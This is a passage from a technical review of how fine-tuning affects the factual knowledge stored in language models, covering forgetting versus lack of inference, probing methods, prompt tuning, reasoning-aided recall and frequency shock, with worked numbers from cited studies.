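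The fine-tuned models' mistakes provide a further test. If a model answers "zebra" for Munich, and the zebra stands for Asia, its answer translates back to "Asia". For each of the 37,571 errors on held-out subjects, the researchers checked whether the translated answer was among the probe's top three answers or the original model's top three when asked directly. When an error had several possible explanations, the researchers split the credit equally among them. The probe's answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors. The original model's own answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

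This is valuable because it concerns individual subjects, not just whole relations. But about two-thirds of the errors aren't explained by either ranking, so the probe is far from fully explaining what fine-tuning does.

The main correlation is less surprising given that training a probe on some places and testing it on others is a small version of the fine-tuning experiment. In both cases a learner has to extend answers from some subjects to the rest, which recall doesn't require. Some of the probe's advantage may come from this resemblance. Even so, full fine-tuning could have changed any weight in the model and used answers the model already gave correctly. It apparently used those answers much less than the structure that the probe could read.

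The evidence is also correlational. Mehri and Schütze did not test whether making a hard-to-read relation easier to read would cause its labels to carry over. The experiments with varied biographies come closer to such a test, because changing the wording changed both the encoding and the success of fine-tuning, but they used small models and invented people.

### What a relation has to offer

Whether facts are hard-coded depends on the relation. A model trained to label European places "crab" can attach the label to whatever its representations of those places have in common, and then apply it to Munich. Each Gene Ontology term has its own identifier, so a model cannot infer a term's identifier from those of other terms. Arbitrariness alone does not explain the difference, because "crab" is as arbitrary a label for Europe as GO:0005634 is for the nucleus.

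Even when every answer in a relation is unique, a model may still be able to infer the answers if they resemble their subjects, as gene symbols resemble protein names. But the model has to represent the regularity in a form that training can use. Training may be able to use the representation of continents in one model but not in another, and a model may be unable to infer a two-step fact until it learns to bring the first answer to the right layer.

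One set of training data can contain both kinds of fact. In the biographies they generated, Allen-Zhu and Li chose each person's birthplace at random, while the person's employer determined the city where they worked. But so many of the companies were based in New York that a model could score well by always answering New York. Correct answers about where held-out people worked are evidence of inference only if the model scores higher than that baseline.

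## How to tell forgetting from a lack of inference

Erasure and loss of access predict that a model will do worse on questions about facts it knew before fine-tuning, while hard-coding predicts that it won't improve on questions about facts it didn't know. An overall score combines the two groups of questions, so it can't separate losses in the first from a lack of gains in the second.

### Why one score cannot decide

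In an invented example, a model answers 300 of 1,000 held-out questions correctly before fine-tuning. The number it gets right afterwards is 300, minus those it now gets wrong, plus any others it now gets right.

| Outcome | Known facts kept | Known facts lost | New facts gained | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 60 | 10 | 25% |
| B | 300 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| C | 240 | 60 | 60 | 30% |

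Hard-coding alone would produce outcome B. Outcome C gives the same score, but the model has lost a fifth of what it knew and gained 60 facts that it should not have gained through hard-coding. Accuracy before and after training is therefore not enough to work out how many answers the model lost, as *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) notes.

In outcome A, the low score and the fall in the score have different causes. The score is low mainly because the model never knew most of the facts. Of the 750 questions it now gets wrong, it also got 690 wrong at the start. The score fell from 30% to 25% because the 60 losses outnumbered the 10 gains.

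### Sorting the facts and counting the changes

To separate these outcomes, a researcher has to sort the held-out facts into known and unknown before training, using a repeated test such as SLiCK, and then compare the model's answers on each fact before and after training. The loss rate is the share of known facts that the model gets wrong after training, and the gain rate is the share of unknown facts that it gets right. In outcome A, the loss rate is 20% (60 of 300) and the gain rate is 1.4% (10 of 700).

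Random variation in the answers can produce both losses and gains. Suppose the model always answers 180 of the 1,000 questions correctly, answers another 240 correctly half the time, and never gets the rest right. It will answer about 300 correctly on a single test. If the researcher repeats the test without training the model, about 60 of those answers will turn wrong and about 60 others will turn right, which is outcome C. The researcher can estimate this turnover by testing the model twice before training. Always taking the most probable answer removes the randomness, but a slight change in the weights can still swap two answers that are nearly tied.

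Models can guess correctly on multiple-choice tests, and Harmon and colleagues' correction for lucky guesses can be too small. When a model scores 80% on four-option questions, about 6.7% of its answers are lucky by their estimate. If the model is still guessing on the same questions after training, three-quarters of those lucky answers should become wrong, which is 5% of all questions. The correction would subtract only 1.3%, because it multiplies the 6.7% by the model's overall error rate of 20%.

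The number of checks also affects how many facts count as lost. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi counted a fact as lost if the model got it wrong at least once in 20 checks. Under that rule, a fact with an independent 5% chance of coming out wrong at each check would have a 64% chance of counting as lost. The rule also inflates gains, so counts from a single checkpoint, chosen in advance, are easier to interpret.

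### Controls for losses and for gains

A control run trained only on known facts, like the one Kaplan and colleagues used, shows whether learning new facts caused the losses. If the control loses as many known facts as the run trained on new ones, the cause is something both runs share, such as the question format. The control cannot show whether the lost facts were erased or the model became worse at recalling them. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that worse recall may explain some of the losses they found.

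The control is just as useful for interpreting gains. If the known-only run also gains 60 unknown facts, the new facts in the other run are not needed to explain that gain. Practice at answering has probably made some weakly stored facts easier to recall. Only gains beyond those in the control might come from inference from the new facts.

Fine-tuning only on facts the model already knows may hardly change its weights, so new facts about random identifiers make a good second control. They give the model as much to learn as other new facts do, but interfere little with what it already knows.

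A lack of gains is evidence of hard-coding only if the experiment could have detected inference. To check this, the researcher can train the same model in the same way on a relation that has a pattern, such as continents relabelled as animals. If the model extends those labels to new places but gains no new identifiers, the training method probably didn't cause the lack of gains.

### Checking the format and the spread of answers

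A model can fail held-out questions about facts it still recalls in another format, which is neither forgetting nor a lack of inference. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on biographies of 10,000 invented people, then on questions about half of them, and tested it on questions about the other half. It answered only 35.9% of the new questions correctly, yet it still recalled 97.2% of the details when completing the biographies.

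Accuracy depended strongly on where a detail came in the biography. It was 78.9% for birth dates, which came first, and 16.4% for employers, which came fifth. The model had learned to produce an employer after a long passage about the person, and a short question did not produce the same internal representation. When Zhang and colleagues mixed the questions in with the biographies from the start, overall accuracy on the new questions rose to 74.7%. A researcher should therefore test facts that seem lost in the form the model learned them, as well as with the fine-tuning questions.

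Another check is to put the fact in the prompt and ask the question again. If the model still fails, it has trouble reading or answering the question, so the failure is weak evidence that it forgot the fact. O'Neill and colleagues ran this check on 20 invented facts they had never taught the model.

If the wrong answers are mostly the same few, or are answers to the new facts, they are probably outscoring correct answers that the model still knows. The researcher can test this by excluding those wrong answers and checking whether the correct one now ranks first. In the attention-only model of Palit and colleagues, it still did for 83% of the old facts after 500 steps, only slightly fewer than at the low point. But a shorter list of candidates makes the task easier. A model choosing at random among ten answers is right 10% of the time, so the researcher should run the same ranking on facts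 the model never learned, for comparison.

### Looking for surviving traces

After ruling out these problems, the researcher can look for a lost fact in four common ways. The table shows what each explanation predicts for each way, and for the counts of losses and gains.

| Test | Erasure | Loss of access | Hard-coded and never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known held-out facts | Losses | Losses | No losses predicted |
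| Unknown held-out facts | No prediction | No prediction | No gains |
| Changed prompt | Answer stays lost | Answer returns | No answer to recover |
| Likelihood of the right answer against similar wrong ones | No advantage | Advantage remains | No advantage |
| Linear probe | Cannot pick out the right answer | Can pick it out | Cannot pick it out |
| Relearning | As slow as for a new fact | Faster | As slow as for a new fact |

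In the last four rows, an erased fact looks the same as one the model never learned. Only a test before fine-tuning can distinguish them.

If a model gives the right answer after the prompt is changed, that is the most direct evidence that it had lost access to a stored fact, because the model itself produces the answer. If the researcher used the right answer to find the prompt, as Sun and colleagues did, running the same search on facts the model never learned shows how often the search succeeds without a stored fact.

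Likelihood can reveal a fact that no prompt brings back, provided the measure corrects for similar statements also becoming more likely. Zhou measured the probability of the right answer as a share of the total probability of eight answers that fit the question. If all eight become more likely by the same factor, the share doesn't change.

A low likelihood does not prove erasure either. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes an edit meant to remove a fact about the Eiffel Tower from a small Qwen model. The probability the model gave the fact fell from about 95% to 1 in 7,400 (a rise in negative log-likelihood from 0.05 to 8.91). After two further edits aimed at other concepts, it recovered to about 1 in 130 (4.85). Some of the fact, or of the model's means of retrieving it, must have survived the first edit.

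A linear probe needs a baseline from facts that the model cannot have stored. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public. With plain questions, the probes scored 71–83% on material from the training text and 51–64% on events after it ended. But when the prompt included five solved examples, the probe for the largest model scored 70% on one set of later events. A probe can therefore score well even when the model has not stored the facts.

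If a fact appeared in the training text, Ye and colleagues interpret a wrong answer together with weak internal signals to mean that the fact was erased. This interpretation is too strong for rare facts, because a model may encounter a fact once in training without storing it.

### How fast a fact comes back

Relearning speed is the most sensitive of these tests, but it is easy to misuse. Retraining on a lost fact teaches the fact afresh, so almost any fact will come back eventually. The evidence lies in how much faster it comes back than a comparable fact that the model never learned:

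savings = improvement on the lost fact − improvement on the comparison fact

Both improvements are measured over the same few updates, each from its own starting point.

In Zhou's experiment, each relearning run covered one fact and started from the same stage of training, so practice on one fact could not help another. Completely new facts took a median of just under four updates to reach a 90% share of the probability. Previously learned facts took about 0.7 fewer updates than comparison facts whose names and answers the model had seen only separately. The advantage was largest after about two updates and had almost disappeared by the sixteenth. A researcher who first checked after 20 updates would have found no advantage and might have wrongly concluded that the facts had been erased.

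The savings also didn't track how much the model seemed to have forgotten. While the model trained on other facts, the advantage of the previously learned facts in its answers shrank and then partly returned, but the savings stayed almost level between steps 50 and 250. Relearning speed therefore gives information that the answers alone do not.

Zhou tried to make the model forget the facts completely by training it on wrong answers at a high learning rate. This almost removed the facts' remaining advantage, but it ruined the model's predictions in general, so savings measured at that point would have been meaningless. Zhou had planned to treat two models as equivalent if the distance between their predictions was below 0.03, but the experiment showed that models with the same learning history and different random seeds were 0.04 apart.

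*Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that had learned one language and then another. The models had an advantage in relearning the first language, and the researchers swapped groups of layers with comparison models to find where that advantage came from. The advantage could come from general structure and need not involve any single stored item, because a language's sounds and patterns recur throughout it.

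### Results that fit more than one explanation

If training a model on some of the old facts also restores the others, that is strong evidence that it had only lost access to them, provided the facts are arbitrary, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues on invented people. The same recovery would be ambiguous if the facts were which continent each city is in. A model that had lost the stored answer for Munich could infer it after practice on Paris and Rome, because it represents the three cities similarly. This makes regular relations the best choice for testing inference, but a poor one for testing whether stored facts survive.

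If relearning a fact takes somewhat less training than learning it from scratch, the fact may have partly eroded, or it may be intact but hard to retrieve. It is more likely to be intact if a new prompt also brings back the right answer. If every test is negative, erasure is the best explanation, though a trace could remain in a form that none of the tests can detect.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did not examine the model's internals for the 24 known Gene Ontology pairs it lost, so it is unclear whether training erased those pairs or only led other answers to outscore them. Some may have been near-ties.

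Both kinds of forgetting can occur in one run. When Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on real products, removing one direction from each weight update restored 24 of the 32 points of recall that the model had lost. The other 8 points could reflect facts that were erased, or facts hidden by parts of the update that the edit left in place.

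## What a frozen model can reveal

Even when the weights are frozen, the result of every test for a surviving fact depends on how the researcher questions the model. The wording of a question, the examples placed before it and the data used to train a classifier can hide a stored fact or supply an answer the model never stored.

### Filling in a blank

Petroni and colleagues published LAMA, an influential early benchmark, in 2019. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) used a subset of about 34,000 facts from 41 Wikidata relations. Each relation has one handwritten sentence with a blank for the answer, such as "Dante was born in ____". The model is right if its most probable word for the blank matches the recorded answer, which is always a single token. LAMA has no training data, so researchers can test a pretrained model as it is.

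BERT filled in 31.1% of the blanks correctly. Petroni and colleagues treated such scores as a lower bound on what a model has stored, because a better wording might bring out more facts. For example, LAMA tested citizenship with sentences of the form "Jens Evensen is … citizen", and BERT filled in this one with "Danish". The benchmark expected a country's name, and BERT scored 0% on the whole relation. With the wording "is a citizen of", it scored 41.5%.

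But a correct answer can also be a guess, such as Rome for the birthplace of someone with an Italian name. When researchers removed the facts whose names hinted at the answer, BERT's score fell from 31.1% to 21.8%. The original score is therefore a lower bound on how many questions BERT can answer correctly, but not necessarily on how many of the facts it has stored.

Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, considered this kind of test the purest available, because the model receives no training that could teach it the task. They also warned that failure does not show that an ability is missing, since the wording may be the cause. For their own tests, which mostly concerned reasoning, they tried several wordings and kept the one with the highest average accuracy, so even a test without training can involve a small search for good results.

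### Solved examples and repeated attempts

A few-shot prompt helps when a model has stored a fact but gives the wrong kind of answer. Two solved examples that pair people with countries would show BERT's successors that the answer should be "Norway", not "Norwegian". The examples change the model's activations but not its weights.

The examples in a prompt can also influence which answer the model gives. If every example has the answer "France", the model may become more likely to say "France" next. In the SliCK test, the model got the "maybe known" facts right with some examples and wrong with others, so a researcher using a single prompt would have counted each fact as simply right or wrong.

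Repeated sampling can find right answers that are not the model's first choice. If a right answer has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An answer with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. But a model that picked at random from 200 countries would also have a 39% chance of naming the right one at least once in 100 attempts. Sampling many times is therefore more informative for relations with very many possible answers.

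For *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues chose four such relations: a person's spouse, a book's author, a musician's record label and a product's manufacturer. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with seven to nine billion weights. At least one sampled answer was right for 44% of questions, compared with 21% answered correctly when the models took the most probable token at each step. Some of the extra right answers may have been guesses.

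### Prompts trained on other facts

Zhong and colleagues developed OptiPrompt to find better prompts for LAMA. It trains a few input vectors for each relation on 800 facts not in LAMA. The vectors have the same format as BERT's word vectors but need not correspond to any word. With these prompts, BERT scored 48.6%, 6.4 points more than with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for strings of ordinary tokens.

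This does not mean that BERT had stored 6.4% more of the facts than AutoPrompt could find. A prompt trained on one set of facts may learn patterns that help with others, even if the two sets do not overlap. Zhong and colleagues investigated this with several controls:

- **Simple classifiers with no language model.** Always giving the most common training answer for a relation scored 17.3% on LAMA. A classifier that linked words in the subject's name to answers scored 24.6%, and 62% on manufacturers, where names like "Chevrolet Impala" give the answer away.
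- **A BERT with random weights.** This network has stored no facts, yet trained prompts got about 20% of a slightly smaller test set right. They did so mostly by making the network give the most common answer every time. On the continent relation this scored 72%, because that share of the places were in Antarctica.
- **A BERT with random word vectors.** Here the researchers randomised only the vectors that represent the input words. It is easier to find effective prompts for this network than for a fully random one, so it gives another estimate of what the prompts can learn.
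- **Fine-tuned versions of both randomised networks.** These could learn patterns that a short prompt could not, so they give a better estimate of how many answers the training facts reveal.

The researchers then split LAMA into easy facts, which the name-based classifier or a fine-tuned randomised network could predict, and hard facts, which none of them could.

| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
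|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beat handwritten prompts by 11.1 points overall but by only 2.4 points on hard facts, so most of its advantage probably came from patterns in the training data. OptiPrompt beat AutoPrompt by a further 6.3 points on the hard facts, so those patterns probably explain less of its gain. Some of the hard facts may still have been predictable in ways the controls missed.

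Training can also hide facts. BERT correctly predicted which continent Snowdon is on with one of the earlier prompts, but predicted "Antarctica" with OptiPrompt. Changing one word of a prompt can have a similar effect. Adding "a" to the end of "has the position of" raised the share of cases in which BERT predicted "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%, while the correct share was 27.3%.

This problem should be much smaller for Gene Ontology identifiers, which are arbitrary, so a trained prompt could learn little beyond their format.

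### Scoring answers from the activations

A linear probe can test an answer that the model does not produce. The researcher gives the model a question together with a proposed answer, records the activations h in one layer, and computes

score = w · h + b

Training adjusts only the probe's parameters, w and b, to score right answers higher than wrong ones. Mehri and Schütze used a related probe to predict which relations would support generalisation. *Inside-Out* compares the information in a model's activations with the information in its output probabilities.

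Gekhman and colleagues measured both in the same way. For each question, they collected the 1,000 sampled answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and formed every possible pair of a right and a wrong answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to a given scoring method, is

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs.

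| Scoring method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same probability, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of calling the answer correct when asked | 5 of 8 |
| Linear probe | 8 of 8 |

The first three scores are external because they use only the model's output probabilities, while the probe's score is internal. In this example, a probe could have succeeded by favouring answers that repeat a word from the question, so the full results matter more. Across about 1,700 questions, the probe had a higher average K than the best external score for all 12 combinations of model and relation.

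The average gap of 40% is a relative difference in K, such as a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. It does not mean that the models had stored 40% more facts than they could state. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score beats every possible external one. They could test only three external scores, with one wording of each question, and they note that a better prompt might have improved the models' answers considerably. Their result is good evidence that activations contain information these three scores don't capture, but weaker evidence that no prompt could have elicited it.

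In the extreme cases, which made up 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked a right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The model gave each of these answers a probability below 1%. If the probe had merely learned to recognise answers to which the model gave a high probability, it would have ranked these low.

The practical benefit was smaller. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer whenever sampling had missed it raised accuracy to 32.0%. Much of what the probe could recognise therefore didn't help answer questions, because the correct answer was not among the model's samples.

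### Recognising an answer without producing it

The best external score in every comparison in *Inside-Out* came from asking the model whether a proposed answer was correct. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this ability to verify facts develops separately from the ability to generate them. They taught 150 invented facts to eight open models through full fine-tuning and tested the models throughout. The models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. Further training on unrelated facts made generation collapse, while verification declined more gradually and levelled off at a higher score.

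We would expect this if further training mainly makes facts harder to reach. But generating an answer is also a more demanding test than verifying a statement, and a partly eroded fact might be enough for verification. In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on new answers to the same questions. The models began to generate the new answers but accepted both the new and old ones as correct. A "yes" can therefore show that an association has survived, but not that the model treats it as the current answer.

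Guessing also helps more with verification than with generation. It would average 50% on the verification test and almost 0% on the generation test. On basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 generated the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, for an average of 84%. If the model knew some of the scores and guessed yes or no on the rest, it would need to know 68% of them to average 84%. That is still more than it could generate, but the gap is about half as large as it was before accounting for guessing. Partial knowledge, such as which team won, could explain some of the remaining gap.

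Calderon and colleagues found that most models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. When the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall and that the models have the association in both directions.

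A simpler explanation is that the answer options let the model use the fact in the direction it learned. Suppose a model has learned that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the reversed question asks which band played its first gig there. If Oasis is one of the options, the model can start from "Oasis" and check whether their first gig was at the Boardwalk. Good performance on multiple-choice questions is evidence that the model stores the fact, but it does not show that the model stores it in both directions.

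### Reasoning before answering

A model can also recall more facts, with no change to its weights, when it writes out its reasoning before answering. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, models designed to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but failed to recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they did not seem to have stored. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini-3-Pro, recall rose by 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points on those from popular ones.

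In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps with questions that seem to require only one fact. They used three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. With up to 100 attempts at each question, reasoning always increased the chance of finding a right answer, and in one case nearly doubled it. Questions labelled as complex did not clearly benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that the models were mostly recalling facts rather than deriving them.

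Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching reasoning on explained only part of the gain. Normal reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so the repeated sentence provided most of the gain on a single attempt. Over many attempts, it never matched real reasoning, and beyond a certain length, adding more repetitions made the results worse.

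Recalling related facts helped too. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that answered the question, and put the rest in a prompt with reasoning switched off. These lists worked better than meaningless text of similar length. However, the researchers did not remove every mention of the answer, so some lists may have made the model more likely to give it simply by including the name.

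The related facts in the model's reasoning can also be false. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Hard questions probably cause both wrong facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They still found a smaller difference, but they inferred it from the slope of a line fitted to noisy percentages, and noise alone can flatten such a slope.

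Davidson and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in generation when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 used more reasoning effort. The difference may come from their questions about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, since it is hard to think of related facts that would help a model recall a particular number. They also varied the amount of reasoning, and going from a little to a lot may help less than going from none to some.

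Reasoning is therefore a good way to find stored facts, but the result is harder to interpret if the model could have inferred the answer. Calderon and colleagues excluded reasoning from their test of storage for this reason. Inference is not a concern with arbitrary facts about invented people.

### When the probe supplies the answer

The main objection to trained probes is that a probe may have learned the answer during its own training. Keeping the tested facts out of its training data is necessary, but the LAMA controls showed that this is not sufficient. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues also removed some indirect clues. For example, a person who was the subject of a training question about marriage could not be the answer to a test question.

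They also trained the probe on questions that the model answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. If the right answers came mostly from questions the model can answer and the wrong ones from questions it can't, the probe could learn to detect familiar questions without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. They did not test whether the usual approach would have caused this problem.

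Researchers can predict much of what a language model knows without examining it. In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) used embedding models, which are separate networks that turn text into vectors. They trained a linear layer on these vectors to predict whether a language model would accept a true statement. For Llama-3.1-8B, predictions from the best embedding model were right 82% of the time on one dataset, compared with 73% for a classifier trained on Llama's own activations and 67% for always predicting the more common outcome.

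A probe that predicts which facts a model knows may therefore be responding to how famous the subject is or what kind of fact it is. *Inside-Out* compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which removes most of the benefit of those cues. Running the same probe on a network with random weights shows how much the probe can learn from its training examples alone.

Talmor and colleagues used another control, which removes most of the language from the test. One of their tasks was to decide whether one person is older or younger than another, given their ages. They froze the models' representations and trained only the small network that turns them into an answer. They then repeated the training with inputs reduced to two numbers and a blank, and with nonsense words as the answers. RoBERTa-large, a model similar to BERT, fell from nearly perfect accuracy to chance. A version of BERT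 lost only 15 points on average, which suggests that it had learned much of the task from the training examples.

Even if a probe has not learned the answer, it may detect information that the model does not use. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probes with direct questions on two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate on all three sets of questions, by 0.7 to 20.6 points. But confident disagreements between the probe and the model were rare, except on one set, where the model's direct answers were close to chance. More often, the model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure. A probe that gives the right answer a probability of 55% counts as correct, but this is weak evidence that the model has stored the fact.

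Liu and colleagues also combined the two methods. On science questions, GPT-J scored 84.1% when asked directly, 88.6% with the probe and 90.5% with both. The direct answers therefore contained some information that the probe missed, so a probe's failure does not show that a fact is absent.

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Dai and colleagues did something similar in their self-patching experiments. The right answers those experiments produced are stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a classifier's score is.

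The comparison between probes and direct questions is also uneven, because the probe is trained on many labelled examples and the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers and then asked it directly, the model beat the probe on two of the three question sets. Some of a probe's advantage may therefore come from training on the task rather than from access to hidden facts.

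## Frozen and fine-tuned models compared on the same facts

Fine-tuning a model on one set of facts can raise its score on another set, even as the model loses some answers it used to get right. Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, investigated when the gains outweigh the losses. They used T5, a Google model with 11 billion weights. T5 was pretrained to restore missing stretches of text, so they could test a fact by leaving a blank for the answer.

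The comparison covered three ways of getting answers. In the zero-shot test, the frozen model saw only the question. In the few-shot test, it also saw ten solved examples of the same relation. In the third test, the model was fine-tuned on 30,000 facts and then asked about others.

### Three degrees of match

Kazemi and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning taught the model which answers to expect, so they varied how well the training answers matched the test answers.

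- **Close match:** Both sets were natural samples of facts from Wikidata. The training data contained 84% of the different answers in the test, and the common answers were mostly the same in both sets (a correlation of 0.68 between their frequencies).
- **Medium match:** The test was the same, but within each relation every training answer appeared equally often. The training data contained 96% of the test answers, but the correlation fell to 0.30.
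- **No shared answers:** The researchers divided the facts so that no answer appeared in both sets.

The table shows how often the model's top answer was right, averaged over relations.

| Method | Close match | Medium match | No shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, zero-shot | 35.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% |
| Frozen, few-shot | 47.0% | 42.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 51.9% | 43.6% | 18.0% |

With a close match, fine-tuning beat the few-shot prompt by 4.9 points. With a medium match, the lead was 0.8 points, little more than the standard deviation across different choices of prompt examples (0.56 points). When the sets shared no answers, the fine-tuned model did worse than the same model without fine-tuning or prompt examples. A much smaller T5, with 60 million weights, fell further in that case, from 12.6% to 5.9%.

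The few-shot score also dropped between the first two columns, although the test facts were the same. The few-shot examples came from the training data, so they can also bias a model toward the wrong answers.

For questions about birthplaces, Kazemi and colleagues sorted the answers by hand. Their counts make it possible to separate losses from gains.

| Training data | Right when frozen (zero-shot) | Lost | Gained | Right when fine-tuned |
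|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | 115 | 26 | 126 | 215 |
| Medium match | 115 | 58 | 65 | 122 |
| No shared answers | 63 | 60 | 2 | 5 |

In the medium match, the model lost half of its original right answers, even though its total rose from 115 to 122 out of 944.

Many of the gains came from learning what kind of answer to give. For 90 of the 126 questions gained with the close match, the frozen model had named the right country and the fine-tuned model named the city. The frozen model had answered 116 questions with something other than a place, usually a year. The fine-tuned model named a place for all 116, but the right one for only 11. Learning the format helped much less when the frozen model's answer was not even partly right.

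### Frequency shock

When asked where Marat Makhmutov was born, the frozen model correctly answered "Moscow". After fine-tuning on data in which Moscow and Baku were each the answer to five birthplace questions, it answered "Baku". Moscow is normally the more common answer, appearing 13 times in LAMA, for example, compared with 4 for Baku. Training that presents the two equally often makes Baku more likely than the model had previously learned, an effect Kazemi and colleagues call frequency shock.

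An invented calculation shows how it can change an answer. Suppose the frozen model gives Moscow twice the probability of Baku for this person, and its general expectation is the 13-to-4 ratio from LAMA. If training replaces that ratio with 1 to 1, the odds become

new odds = 2 × (1 / 3.25) ≈ 0.62

Baku is now the more likely answer, even though nothing the model stores about Makhmutov has changed. If Moscow had started out ten times as likely, it would still lead by about 3 to 1.

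In the extreme case, called range shift, the model mostly gives answers it saw in training. A model fine-tuned on Gene Ontology identifiers is at risk of this because the training and test sets cannot share answers. Counting the wrong identifiers that came from the training set would show whether range shift contributed to the losses in that experiment.

Earlier work, including *BERTnesia*, would have counted the Makhmutov answer as forgotten. Kazemi and colleagues prefer frequency shock as the explanation because the errors followed the frequencies of the answers. They compared ten common cities with ten rarer places before and after training on the medium match. After training, the model predicted the common cities almost a third less often and the rarer places six times as often. The share of these predictions that were correct rose from 41.2% to 68.5% for the common cities and fell from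 47.9% to 14.4% for the rarer places. We would expect this pattern if the model now needed stronger evidence to predict "London" and weaker evidence to predict "Oldham", but not if training had erased facts at random.

London was the right answer to 19% of the birthplace questions lost with the medium match, but to only 6% of all birthplace questions. This is weaker evidence, because the frozen model often named common cities and so probably got a disproportionate number of London questions right to begin with, some perhaps by guessing. The result with no shared answers is more convincing, since the new answer came from the training data in 59 of the 60 losses.

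These results do not prove that the lost facts were still intact. Kazemi and colleagues did not correct the fine-tuned model's scores for the change in frequencies and check whether the right answers came back, as Palit and colleagues later did for a similar shift. The top-five results hint that many would have come back. With no shared answers, fine-tuning made the right answer less likely to rank first, but the fine-tuned model ranked it in the top five for 32.4% of questions, compared with 31.7% for the frozen model in the zero-shot test.

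The problem also occurs in newer models. In the LoRA experiments, Llama 3.1 showed a similar bias toward a few answers, giving one French town as the answer to thousands of questions.

### Combining the two models

The frozen and fine-tuned models made different mistakes, so Kazemi and colleagues averaged the two models' scores for each answer. Combining the fine-tuned and few-shot models raised accuracy to 53.5% with the close match and 46.9% with the medium match, better than either model alone. With no shared answers, the combination scored 26.2%, slightly below the few-shot model's 27.0%.

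Mean scores across the three tests were 37.8% for fine-tuning, 38.9% for the few-shot prompt and 42.2% for the two combined by averaging. Kazemi and colleagues report 42.5%, a relative gain of 12.4% over fine-tuning, when they also changed the training to protect the original model's expectations. Averaging alone produced 4.4 of the 4.7 percentage points gained.

Choosing perfectly between the two models on each question would have scored 52.9% with the medium match. The fine-tuned model scored 43.6%, so on about 9% of questions, only the few-shot model was right. The combination can recover some of these answers because the frozen copy still has the original weights, so recovering them doesn't show what remains in the fine-tuned weights.

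### Fine-tuning against better prompts

Fine-tuning BERT on facts worked better than earlier methods of tuning prompts for a frozen model, but not better than OptiPrompt. Fichtel, Kalo and Balke (2021), in *Prompt Tuning or Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned BERT on up to 1,000 facts for each of LAMA's 41 relations. The fine-tuned model filled in 48.4% of the blanks correctly, compared with 43.3% for the best prompt-tuning method they considered and 31.1% for BERT with handwritten prompts. OptiPrompt, published the same year, did just as well as the fine-tuned model while keeping BERT's weights frozen.

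In the clearest result, BERT's accuracy was only 6.4% when bare phrases such as "Albert Einstein place of birth" replaced natural sentences. After fine-tuning on such phrases, it did as well as with full sentences.

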